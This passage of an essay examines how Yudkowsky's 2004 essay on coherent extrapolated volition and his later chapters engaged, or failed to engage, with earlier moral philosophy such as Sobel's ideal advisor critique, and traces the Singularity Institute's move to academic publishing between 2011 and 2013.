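The advisor could forget the tour before entering the convent and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life suddenly and from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so the advisor could still misjudge its worth. The procedure might even drive her insane. Consulting her at several stages doesn't help, because she may give different advice after the convent than after the tour, and any rule for choosing between the two answers seems arbitrary. The question of what she would want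 if fully informed then has no single answer that anyone should trust.

The 2004 essay contains no direct reply. Yudkowsky explains "knew more" with facts such as the location of the diamond, and doesn't discuss knowledge that a person can get only by living a certain way. When a reader asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described adding knowledge to a mind, having it think for a year, and seeing what its opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. The experiences in those years, and their order, could affect that opinion.

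Yudkowsky's notion of spread covers part of this. If the woman would prefer the convent after one sequence of experiences and the band after another, her volition has spread and the AI should leave both options open. It would not force the wrong life on her, but it would not have found out which was better for her either. That is good enough for the "emergency first aid" he mostly wanted from CEV, since people who disagree about whether to join a convent can still agree that they would rather not die.

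Spread won't reveal the problem if idealisation distorts everyone's judgement in the same direction. Sobel also argued that an ideal advisor, accustomed to a much richer existence, might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. If all the extrapolated people thought so, the AI would find strong coherence. Distance should protect us here, as it does with the cheesecake, because the AI is supposed to be reluctant to act on wishes we can't understand. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about this part of the essay, and decided that his rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the starting program because they could make the program too hard to improve. The remaining safeguard is the "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it, but he was not sure that the design would need one.

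### Rewriting the essay for a journal

In 2011 Muehlhauser, who had never published in a philosophy journal, wrote a forum post on how the institute could do so. In it he imagined going back to 2004 and preparing the CEV essay for submission with Yudkowsky. They would begin with the existing work on ethical machines, which had no settled name. Peter Danielson had called it "artificial morality" in 1992, Colin Allen and others had called it "computational ethics" in 2000, and Yudkowsky's own term was "friendly AI". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky would choose one of these terms and define it.

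Next they would replace most of the essay's vocabulary. Philosophers already discussed "volition" under headings such as informed desire. Muehlhauser called this literature massive and precise, and named Sobel's 1994 article as a major paper in it. "Spread" would become "uncertainty," and "muddle" would become "inconsistency." They could introduce a new term only after explaining the old one and arguing that it was inadequate.

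His most serious criticism was that "extrapolation" blended correcting a person's means with changing their ends. Fred wants the diamond for its own sake and box A only as a way to get it. Telling him where the diamond is changes which box he wants, but he still wants the diamond. Growing up for decades among other people could change what he wants for its own sake. Fred can check the first kind of change against something he already wants, but if his ends change, his present desires may not be enough to judge whether the change is an improvement.

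In the essay, Yudkowsky is less confused about this than Muehlhauser suggests. He counts the box as a short-distance extrapolation and Fred's repudiation of murder as a medium-distance one, so he saw a difference but treated it as a matter of degree. A journal version that only swapped in Muehlhauser's replacement terms would have lost some of the essay's meaning. His list has no entry for "distance", although philosophers had a related concern. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains that the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. "Uncertainty" is also a loose fit for "spread", which includes genuine randomness as well as ignorance.

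Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that the essay needed rewriting, but did not accept that he had overlooked the distinction between means and ends. He had written about it in 2001, in non-standard terms, and had deliberately left it out of the 2004 essay because it led readers into mistakes. He had also opened Sobel's article, hoping for details on how to construct an extrapolated volition, but gave up after a couple of pages because he found it unreadable. He suggested ignoring anything philosophers had written only for one another. By 2011, then, he knew where to find the literature and preferred not to read it, though this doesn't establish why he cited nobody in 2004.

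### Three repairs

Muehlhauser then asked the writer Gwern to summarise Sobel's argument for the forum. Gwern did so in *Against utilitarianism*, noting how much the view Sobel criticised resembled CEV. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended "ideal preference theories" as a promising basis for machine ethics. The fullest treatment was Muehlhauser and Williamson's forum article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which the institute issued in a citable version in May 2013. Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014.

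| Text | Years after the essay | Earlier work it names | Objections it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's forum post (2011) | 7 | The literature on informed desire, including Sobel | None |
| Muehlhauser and Williamson (citable version, 2013) | 9 | Sidgwick, Rawls, Harsanyi, Railton, Rosati and Sobel, with Firth in a note | Three of Sobel's four |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | 10 | Ideal observer theories | That CEV would have to be a correct theory of value |

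Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's future good as what that person would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every available action. In their forum version, they credit Rosati with the name "Ideal Advisor" but don't discuss her objections, and they don't mention Brandt or Lewis.

Their main defence is that CEV has a different purpose from the theories Sobel criticises. Those theories are meant to define what is good for someone, so they need to give the right answer in every case. An AI needs only a method that works well enough for finding out what is good for people. Gwern had reached a similar conclusion. On his reconstruction, Sobel assumes that the judging system must never err, and the argument fails without that assumption.

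The defence is sound but limited, and the 2004 essay doesn't clearly support it. Yudkowsky writes there that CEV's purpose is to ask what solution people want and that it would have no moral authority, which fits the defence. But he also writes that all he can do is take the reply his better-informed self would give and "call it the right answer", which sounds like a definition of rightness. Arbital, a later website that explains ideas in alignment, has pages titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* and *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, and Sobel's objections apply fully to the moral theory.

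To answer Sobel in detail, Muehlhauser and Williamson replace the single advisor with a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade votes on what the actual person should do. This turns conflicting advice into one decision, and no member has to live several lives or lose any memories. The parliament offers no clear protection against members who think the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that no member could compare all the possible lives, which grants Sobel most of his point about experience, and they rely on the parliament's answer being good enough anyway. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as a final solution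 to comparing well-being between people.

Bostrom's comparison is shorter. He describes ideal observer theories in the main text and replies that CEV need not be a moral theory, since it could be a useful way to approximate whatever has value. He gives much more space to choices that Yudkowsky left open, such as whether to include embryos, animals or future people among those whose wishes count. He also considers alternatives, including an AI that tries to do whatever is morally right.

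The format explanation fits this sequence poorly. Muehlhauser and Williamson put their references in a LessWrong post, although no referee had asked for them. Muehlhauser's interest in philosophy and his plan to win academic readers explain the references better. *Superintelligence* fits the format and common-cause explanations equally well, because it was a university-press book by a trained philosopher.

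### Whether earlier reading would have changed the proposal

Yudkowsky wasn't writing for a journal, and Muehlhauser said he did not blame the essay for failing to meet a journal's standards. Yudkowsky also had a problem that Railton and Lewis did not, because CEV has to describe something that an AI could at least approximate, whereas an ideal advisor theory can assume its advisor exists. He illustrated the problem in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* with a philosophy student who tells a chess programmer that the program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones. The advice is true, but the programmer can't use it without a test that a computer can apply.

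Deciding for billions of people adds more difficulties. The ideal advisor theorists wrote mainly about one person's good, and Firth specified an impartial observer instead of combining everyone's wishes. Other philosophers and economists had written a great deal about combining them. Sobel complained that critics of consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best results, had concentrated on how to add up people's good and neglected how to judge a single life. Yudkowsky's argument for including everyone resembles a well-known one by John Rawls, who in 1971 asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing what position they would hold in society. Yudkowsky tells objectors that he will delete their own names from any advice they give him about who should control the AI. Neither Rawls nor the theorists of aggregation had to consider a machine that would act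 on the result and might then rewrite itself, so that part of CEV owes less to them.

Reading the literature on ideal advisors would probably have left much of the proposal unchanged. On the Arbital page about CEV as an alignment target, the AI still does what most people would want if they knew what it knew, could think as fast and had more self-control. Railton's point about advice would have changed little, because in Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolated humanity already decides what program should run in the actual world. Even the parliament, the largest addition of 2013, came from a 2009 blog post by Bostrom about uncertainty between moral theories.

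Sobel's point about experience did change Yudkowsky's view. In 2004 he had proposed to see what people would think after fifty more years of growing up. In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he wrote that a version of himself addicted to heroin would consider heroin an excellent idea, and that he did not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He now leaned towards having the AI work out how his present values would judge a possible future life, including the new desires he would have in it. He admitted that he had not worked out how to care about future selves without simply adopting their wishes. In 2011 he had given up on Sobel's article after a couple of pages, but he went through its objections one by one after Muehlhauser and Williamson summarised them in a forum post.

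## One author in several formats: Yudkowsky's posts, book chapters and conference paper

Yudkowsky published the 2004 essay directly on the web, so its lack of citations might be due to its format. He also wrote two chapters for an academic book and a paper for a refereed conference. If the essay neglects earlier philosophy because it was published informally, the chapters and the paper should deal with that philosophy better.

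Both chapters appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). One, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), surveys experiments on errors of judgement and applies the results to disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. In the other, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly become far more capable than people, so its makers must get its goals right beforehand. The conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), argues that no simple design will produce a safe AI and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail.

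### What the reference lists contain

The table counts each distinct work in a printed reference list once and puts it in one category. The category for Yudkowsky's own circle covers works by him or FHI staff and documents issued by the Singularity Institute. The rest are sorted by subject. Psychology includes anthropology and any study of how people judge or choose, even if it appeared in an economics or law journal. Philosophy includes machine ethics and the philosophy of science.

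| | Chapter on bias (2008) | Chapter on AI (2008) | Conference paper (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 54 | 8 | 0 |
| AI and computing | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Own circle | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **67** | **40** | **9** |
| Names its nearest precedent? | Yes, in psychology | For rapid self-improvement, but not for its points about value | In part |

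Some works fit more than one category, but reclassifying them would not change the overall pattern. About four-fifths of the references in the chapter on bias are from psychology. The three works of philosophy in the chapter on AI are two papers on machine ethics and Elliott Sober's book on natural selection. Neither chapter lists a work of general moral philosophy.

The two chapters had the same author and came out in the same book, so format can't explain the difference between them. The chapter on AI has 40 references, well above the averages of 9 to 15 that database counts give for philosophy articles.

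Yudkowsky's writing on value changed only a little across formats. He named no philosopher in the 2004 essay, cited two papers on machine ethics in 2008 and cited one moral philosopher in 2011. The conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, has a short reference list partly because the paper itself is short. The publisher's record lists it at six pages, and the abstract describes it as a much-shortened form of a longer paper.

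These texts don't establish whether format affected how Yudkowsky cited psychology, because they don't show whether his Sequences posts on bias cited experiments as heavily as his book chapter did. Even a full count of citations in those posts would need careful interpretation, because he had done much of the reading for the book before he began blogging at Overcoming Bias. His draft chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), is dated 31 August 2006 on its title page, and the blog opened that November. Well-referenced posts on the same experiments might therefore owe their references to the chapter.

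### Claims about minds and claims about value

Genre could explain the difference between the chapters, because a survey of experiments has to cite them, while an author can argue for a view about AI with few citations. Comparing passages within each chapter reduces this problem.

In the chapter on AI, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of failing to build a friendly machine. One is technical failure, in which the machine doesn't work as its builders expect. His example is the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with these pictures once it had the power.

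Yudkowsky handles his sources carefully in this passage. To show how a classifier can learn the wrong thing, he tells the story of a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He warns in a note that the story may be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. In another note, he explains that Hibbard read a draft and rejected the comparison with the tank story, and he refers readers to Hibbard's reply and his own answer. The passage cites five works from the reference list in about three pages.

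In a philosophical failure, the builders make what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, believing that communism will make people happier and richer. That belief is a prediction, and an intelligent machine should be able to revise it. If the programmer fixes the political system in advance, the AI can't change course when the prediction fails. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "programming means instead of ends".

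This passage cites nobody, although parts of it have close precedents. Brandt's theory of rational desire also tests desires against better information. Karl Popper argued in 1945 that reformers should prefer small, correctable changes over blueprints for a whole society, because they can't foresee the results. Neither is in the reference list. The passage also distinguishes between means and ends. Three years later, Muehlhauser argued that the 2004 essay blurred that distinction.

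Both passages argue a case, so genre doesn't explain why only one has references. The difference may be partly because Yudkowsky was answering Hibbard in one and had to cite him, whereas he made up the communist programmer in the other.

The chapter on bias is similar. In one experiment it describes, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky gives three competing explanations and cites a source for each. People may be pricing the image of one suffering bird, buying a feeling of moral satisfaction, or naming whatever they would give to any environmental cause.

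He also answers objections to the experiments. In one famous experiment, most people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. One objection is that they may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky responds with a betting game with dice, in which people make a similar mistake but can't misread the options that way. He engages well with the literature, naming the precedents, using the field's terms and dealing with known objections.

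Yudkowsky stops citing sources when he turns to why extinction would matter. He writes that the stakes extend beyond everyone now alive to all the places humanity's descendants might reach. Derek Parfit had defended a similar view in 1984, arguing that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99 per cent, and philosophers have long disputed whether the loss of people who would otherwise have existed is bad at all. The chapter doesn't mention this dispute. It names Popper for his advice to test hypotheses by trying to refute them, but lists no work by him.

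Yudkowsky had no university training in psychology or philosophy and worked for the same institute throughout, so neither his education nor his employer can explain why he treated the two subjects so differently. His opinion of each subject is a better explanation. In the chapter on bias, he urged sceptical readers to consult the primary literature, but he did not give philosophy the same respect.

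### The search for earlier work

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky says that he searched for earlier work on making AI safe and found mainly brief, non-technical papers, unconnected to one another, whose only major shared reference was Asimov's laws of robotics. He wanted a source for his claim that AI researchers were ignoring the problem, but wrote, "I cannot cite an absence of literature". In a footnote, he acknowledges one exception, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, which discusses the ethics and risks of AI and calls for more research.

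The reference list in Yudkowsky's chapter omits the works on "artificial morality" and "computational ethics" that Muehlhauser later named as precedents. Yudkowsky may have missed them because they didn't use his term, "friendly AI", or he may have found them and decided they weren't technical enough.

He added the two machine-ethics papers late. They come from a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that appeared after he had written the chapter. According to a footnote, its articles mostly concern specialised systems of the near future rather than superintelligence. The late additions are a small point in favour of formal publishing, because the book took two years to get from draft to print, which gave him time to notice new work, and having the chapter printed gave him a reason to update it. The printed list gives both papers twice, so nobody checked the additions closely.

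### What the editors could require

As the book's editors, Bostrom and Ćirković could ask for changes or refuse a chapter. They could have asked Yudkowsky to name the moral philosophers closest to his argument, but the book doesn't record whether they did. There was hardly any technical literature on friendly AI for them to ask him to cite. They also had little power over his career, because the Singularity Institute didn't require academic publications.

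The editors also had to check material ranging from supernovae and insurance to pandemics and nuclear war, and no two people could know the nearest precedent for every claim in the volume. They thank one person, the physicist Cosma Shalizi, for a close critical reading of an entire draft. They don't seem to have insisted on a uniform scholarly apparatus either. Most chapters, including the one on bias, suggest further reading, but those on AI, public policy and radiation from space do not.

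Moral philosophy, however, was close to Bostrom's own field, and he still published the chapter on AI with no citations to moral philosophers. He may not have noticed, or he may reasonably have thought that a chapter about risk didn't need them. Either way, review by a trained philosopher did not lead to the references that critics of alignment writing wanted.

Yudkowsky also asked for comments himself, in an email titled *Two draft papers*. He sent it with both chapters to eight mailing lists, mostly for people interested in AI, transhumanism or his institute's work. He warned that he might not have much time for further editing, but said he could still correct any "gross mistakes". The ten people he thanks in the chapter on AI include the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and Hibbard, but no prominent moral philosopher. These readers were better placed to find errors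 about neural networks than to recognise an argument from ethics.

### The conference paper's one moral philosopher

The conference paper cites William Frankena's textbook *Ethics*, which lists many things that people have considered good in themselves, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty and friendship. *Complexity of value*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, explains how the list supports Yudkowsky's position. The items on the list don't seem to reduce to one another, and many have no obvious simple definition that a computer could use, so a short program is unlikely to capture what people care about.

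Value pluralism is the view that there are several irreducible goods. Frankena's textbook is a fair source for it, but the view has well-known opponents. In 1874 Sidgwick argued that people tend to value things like knowledge and beauty roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring, so a long list of goods might have a single underlying principle. The paper's references include nobody who defends that position. According to the wiki page, though, the complexity of value can't be established definitely without first settling on a theory of what makes moral claims true.

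The paper also recommends using human values as a starting point for further reflection. The 2004 proposal takes that approach, and for it Yudkowsky cites a document by Nick Tarleton on the institute's website. That reference keeps readers within the institute's publications, whereas a reference to Railton or Firth would have led them to the philosophers and their critics.

### A colleague's explanation

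In the 2012 forum discussion where he noted the essay's missing citations, Muehlhauser also said that Yudkowsky's papers "still read like long blog posts" and included very few citations. A reader had suggested that the institute could add references to its blog posts with little effort. Muehlhauser replied that this might take much more effort than the reader thought, and that Yudkowsky found that kind of work very difficult.

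Muehlhauser was in a good position to know. He was the institute's executive director and said he had spent three hours the day before discussing friendly AI with Yudkowsky and two others. Stressing how much work references took helped him defend the institute's decision to write papers, but he had little reason to invent an unflattering remark about his most prominent colleague.

Muehlhauser's description of the style is accurate. Yudkowsky addresses readers directly in both chapters and tells stories about himself. "Very few citations" is true of the 2004 essay and the conference paper, but not of the chapter on bias, which has 67 references and an annotated reading list. Yudkowsky could do what he found difficult when he respected the literature. Muehlhauser did not say whether Yudkowsky lacked skill or patience, but Yudkowsky's reaction to Sobel's article suggests he lacked patience.

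### Yudkowsky's own reasons

Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in 2011, in the comments on *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*. He said he had invented his positions in ethics as he needed them for his work on friendly AI, then used Google to find the nearest equivalents in philosophy. These included "reflective equilibrium", Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and "moral functionalism", which explains moral terms by their role in ordinary moral thinking. He thought the philosophers' versions were never quite right, because they started from different premises and were not meant for designing an AI. He added that reinventing a simple idea can take less work than finding and adapting someone else's version.

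Muehlhauser accepted this account of where the ideas came from, but replied that reinvention only sometimes takes less effort. Another reader suggested that people absorb philosophical ideas from their culture without noticing, which would make independent invention hard to establish even for an honest author. A second asked which discussions Yudkowsky had studied and what was wrong with the work of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who had started the debate about moral functionalism. A third defended working in isolation, arguing that it leads to new ideas as well as mistakes and reinventions, and that engaging with the literature too early can reduce all three.

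That defence is strongest for the first draft of an idea, but by 2011 Yudkowsky had been writing about the goals of AI for a decade, so early engagement was no longer the danger. His method of searching for the nearest equivalent of a finished idea can supply a name and some vocabulary, which may be enough for a citation like the one to Frankena. It is much less likely to turn up the objections, because those are usually in articles by critics, and a writer who has already decided that the philosophers' version is inferior has little reason to read them.

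In the chapter on bias, Yudkowsky describes meeting a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics. He asked whether the lawyer would advise a friend to argue his own case in court, and the lawyer fell silent. Yudkowsky concluded that it had never occurred to the man that physics might be as hard as law. Many philosophers would say the same of someone who invents positions in ethics before reading the literature. Yudkowsky could reply that physicists can test the lawyer's theory and show him where he went wrong, while philosophers still disagree about most of the positions Yudkowsky was accused of reinventing. That disagreement is a reason to doubt philosophers' conclusions, but their objections are just as useful to someone whose own proposal might have the same faults.

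## The Singularity Institute's turn to academic publishing, 2011 to 2013

In March 2011 Muehlhauser pointed out in a forum post that the Singularity Institute had existed for ten years without publishing in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought this was true of almost no other research institute of that age. He didn't count conference papers, and he warned that many donors knew the difference between those and journal articles. Over the next fifteen months he argued first for publishing in journals and then against it, before disowning both arguments. By then the institute was regularly publishing academic papers, some with far more references than Yudkowsky had ever used.

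### The case for journals

In the same post where he imagined rewriting Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Muehlhauser gave five reasons to publish. Journal articles would impress donors and make the institute look less like a cult. Short, well-referenced papers would save its staff from repeatedly answering the same questions, such as why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. They would also reach specialists. Muehlhauser's example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who worked on machine ethics but might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not want to spend time on writing that hadn't passed peer review. Finally, journals would bring criticism, some of it valid.

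He wanted references mainly so that outsiders would understand and trust ideas the institute already had, and he did not suggest that staff might find those ideas in older work. He had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics and concluded that the field had not quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. He wrote that staff worked faster when they didn't have to read hundreds of "mostly useless papers".

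Yudkowsky doubted that journals would achieve even that. He asked whether an author who published in a philosophy journal would also have to write a separate essay for anyone who actually wanted to understand the idea. Several readers disagreed, and one said most of the academic philosophy he had read was remarkably clear. Yudkowsky also said that only he and Carl Shulman, who had published papers for the institute as a volunteer, could write such articles, and that he was busy with a book.

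### Second thoughts

A month later Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, got to know the institute better and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that reviewers could be biased and disliked novelty. Web versions of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work seemed to him to have had more readers and more influence than the journal versions. He also thought it was easier to collaborate with academics who already knew how to get past referees, as Shulman was doing.

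By December Muehlhauser was executive director. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that writers often did most of their work after a journal had accepted their article, when they might spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences. Publication then took between four months and two years. He wanted most of the institute's output to be blog posts and working papers. When he recalled his March post, he repeated four of its reasons but not the one about criticism.

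His model was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included the original. The example is persuasive for mathematics, where a competent reader can check a step by thinking it through. But reasoning alone can't reveal that Peter Railton published a similar proposal in 1986, so someone in the discussion has to have read him.

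The argument about readership was also weaker than it looked. One commenter on the April post pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, so their popularity was no reason to avoid journals. A mathematician added that colleagues were somewhat more likely to open a preprint if they knew a major journal had accepted it. Another commenter defended referees because they stop authors from misdescribing rival theories or reviewing earlier work in "a grossly selective way". This was the only point in the exchange that directly addressed the neglect of earlier work.

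### The Rutgers dissertation

The best evidence that specialists could find the institute's writing without a journal came from the same comments. One commenter had just read a doctoral dissertation on how to act when you are unsure which moral claims are true. It came from Rutgers University, whose philosophy department was second in the world on the standard ranking. The dissertation's introduction named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. It discussed Yudkowsky's work at greater length than the other two, although he had published it on the web in 2001 without outside review.

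So an unreviewed web document could influence academic philosophy at a high level. It is unclear how often this happened, because a philosopher who never came across *Creating Friendly AI* would leave no trace in a discussion like this one. A reply to the same comment gave some evidence for conventional publishing. On Google Scholar, both of Yudkowsky's chapters for Bostrom and Cirkovic already had more citations than his 2003 web tutorial on Bayesian reasoning, although they were five years younger. The subjects differ, so publication in the book may not explain the difference. The reader who reported the dissertation also favoured publishing in mainstream venues.

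The dissertation shows that a philosopher had read Yudkowsky's work, but it isn't evidence of whether Yudkowsky had read enough philosophy or whether a referee would have required him to read more.

### The argument of 2012

In June 2012 a LessWrong contributor complained that academic papers were "a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI" and gave eleven reasons. Muehlhauser answered them one by one. His main replies were these:

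| Objection | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| Papers take months or years to appear | The institute usually posted a preprint as soon as the paper was written |
| Journals charge readers | The institute and Bostrom put their papers on their own websites |
| Almost nobody reads papers | Few people read the journals, but many more read the web copies |
| Papers bring prestige only in a narrow circle | The institute cared unusually about that circle |
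| Academia selects for conformity | Plenty of journals would probably take the institute's papers, and some already had |
| Referees are strict and unreliable | Referees had improved two of his book chapters, and he had ignored their useless comments |

Another objection was that the community's ideas had not come from academia. The contributor gave the complexity of human values as an example and said they knew of no idea that had reached the community through a paper. A commenter with a doctorate in experimental psychology replied that cognitive biases and Bayesian decision theory, two of the forum's favourite subjects, had been mainstream in academia for some time. Yudkowsky's own chapter on bias, which has 54 references to psychology, supports the commenter's point.

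Muehlhauser also had a personal reason for writing papers. He said they "kinda-forced" him and his colleagues to write more clearly and connect their claims to the relevant research. By contrast, he said, readers of a long blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could take every other paragraph five different ways and had no references to check. Muehlhauser wrote in both formats, so his account is direct testimony for the format explanation.

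He also said frankly that almost all research on Friendly AI took place in conversations, email threads, mailing lists and forum discussions rather than in papers. He listed five purposes for the institute's papers. Producing original research was not among them, and when he noticed the omission, he chose not to add it. Six months earlier he had estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written" because the conceptual work was finished. He wanted people who could turn existing posts, emails and unwritten ideas into documents.

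These remarks suggest that citation generally came after the thinking. A literature search at that stage can supply the standard name for an idea and perhaps a reply to a known objection, but it is too late to save anyone the work of reinventing the idea. Muehlhauser may well be right that every new field developed in person and on mailing lists long before its ideas reached journals, but specialists who talk informally have usually read the literature of their subject already. If Railton had joined the discussions in 2004, he could have brought his work into them without anyone having to cite it.

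Muehlhauser linked to both of his 2011 posts and said he no longer agreed with either. His new position still gave referees little power. He explained that an academic might spend hundreds of hours on revisions because a career depended on one journal, but the institute's researchers didn't need to. If a journal wanted 30 hours of changes that they didn't think improved a paper, they would go elsewhere. He also expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, might reject a paper he had written with Bostrom, because it was too philosophical and lacked the space to answer all the common objections. A strict length limit can therefore make it harder for a paper to engage with objections in the literature, even in a venue that demands references.

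### Two chapters on superintelligence

The two chapters that Muehlhauser said referees had improved appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume from the academic publisher Springer. In one, Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal preference theories. They had first called the chapter "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". Muehlhauser thought it looked "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI* and asked which of the two a busy academic would be more likely to read. The Rutgers student had chosen *Creating Friendly AI* in 2011, before the new chapter came out.

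Muehlhauser and Helm list 186 works for 17 pages of text. More than fifty are works of general philosophy, from G. E. Moore to Parfit. They cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as an early writer on the difficulty of telling a powerful machine what we want. In a 1984 afterword to a science-fiction novel, he warned that people deceive themselves when they think they know their own wishes and merely can't express them. They also credit the statistician I. J. Good with proposing in 1982 that a machine might learn ethics from examples of behaviour that people call ethical. They connect coherent extrapolated volition to the views of Brandt, Railton and Lewis, and explain that philosophers call such views "ideal preference" or "full information" theories.

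The chapter is far better than the 2004 essay at naming precedents and translating vocabulary, but it engages little with objections. It cites Sobel's 1994 article in the same parenthesis as Brandt, Railton and Lewis, without indicating that Sobel was attacking their approach. Elsewhere it lists thirteen moral theories, each with a reference, and explains that there is no space to consider them. Muehlhauser and Williamson's later forum article mentions fewer philosophers but answers most of Sobel's arguments.

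Adding references did not always make the Institute's writers more careful with sources. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that tells the story of a neural network that learned to detect sunny days instead of tanks. Yudkowsky had told the same story in 2008 and warned that it might be apocryphal. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Yudkowsky's chapter just before the story but omit his warning.

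The other chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, is about whether machines as capable as people would soon lead to far more capable ones. Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* had outlined a chapter with the same full title for the same volume in January 2011, before Muehlhauser's campaign. The outline cites at least twelve works and credits the phrase "intelligence explosion" to Good. Yudkowsky had also named a precedent for rapid self-improvement in 2008, so the institute's citation practice needed less repair on this subject.

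Muehlhauser later posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* on the forum while referees were still reading it. One reader found it considerably better than some earlier drafts, so at least part of the improvement came before the review ended. Muehlhauser and Salamon also dropped a paragraph from an early version, partly because they had no time to check it. The published volume printed a response by Hanson after the chapter, which served a little like a comment thread for the book's readers.

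### A survey that reached a journal

Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser posted a draft of the third publication for comments in November 2012. It surveyed proposals for dealing with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The three had met nobody who knew all the proposals and had not known them all themselves, so searching the literature was itself the research.

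They kept the draft public for a week and then hid it, because future publishers might object to early versions in circulation. Formal publishing can in this way make it harder for outsiders to spot a missing precedent.

In July 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, issued the survey as a technical report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013). MIRI announced that the report had more than 250 references and, at 60 pages, was too long for a journal. However, *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, received the paper in April 2014, accepted it in November and published it online in December as a 33-page invited comment. The journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) has at least 313 references. Sotala and Yampolskiy name an earlier paper by Yampolskiy as the starting point for some of the discussion, and they cite the machine ethics literature that Yudkowsky had mostly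 left out in 2008. But they rely largely on Muehlhauser and Helm to explain why moral philosophy offers no ready-made goals for a machine.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their paper, and they say in a note that the publication schedule left them no time to take proper account of it. In May 2015 they published a *Corrigendum* to the journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) that replaced 33 entries in the reference list, about a tenth of the total. All 33 were works by Ben Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard or Yudkowsky, writers in the field whose work they knew well. Neither the referees nor the journal's staff had caught the errors.

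### Changing the format or the staff

The campaign had begun with a complaint about journals. Two of these three works were book chapters, and the third came out in a physics journal. If format were the main explanation, peer review or the expectation of it would have to account for the large increase in references. Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper is evidence against that. Like Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, it passed peer review, came from the Singularity Institute and argued that human values are hard to specify. But it cited nine works in six pages, or 1.5 per page, while the chapter cited about 11 per page. Page sizes and the demands of the two venues differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

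Muehlhauser cited books and articles in his forum posts, though nobody required it. He was already writing a heavily researched paper on Friendly AI in March 2011, before he had any position at the institute. His method was to download every paper he could find under about ten keywords, skim them all, list the ones that mattered and read those properly. Using several keywords reduces the risk that a writer will search only for a term he invented.

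At the end of summer 2011 the institute hired Muehlhauser, Shulman and Helm. This supports the common-cause explanation, though academic training played a smaller part than that explanation suggests. Muehlhauser had recently left a job in IT. He had told readers that enjoying research was probably the most important quality for this kind of writing, and that people with brilliant ideas who disliked research should find a co-author who enjoyed it. In 2012 a commenter suggested that proper literature reviews would stop Yudkowsky from reinventing other people's work. Another replied that Muehlhauser and his remote research assistants were taking care of that.

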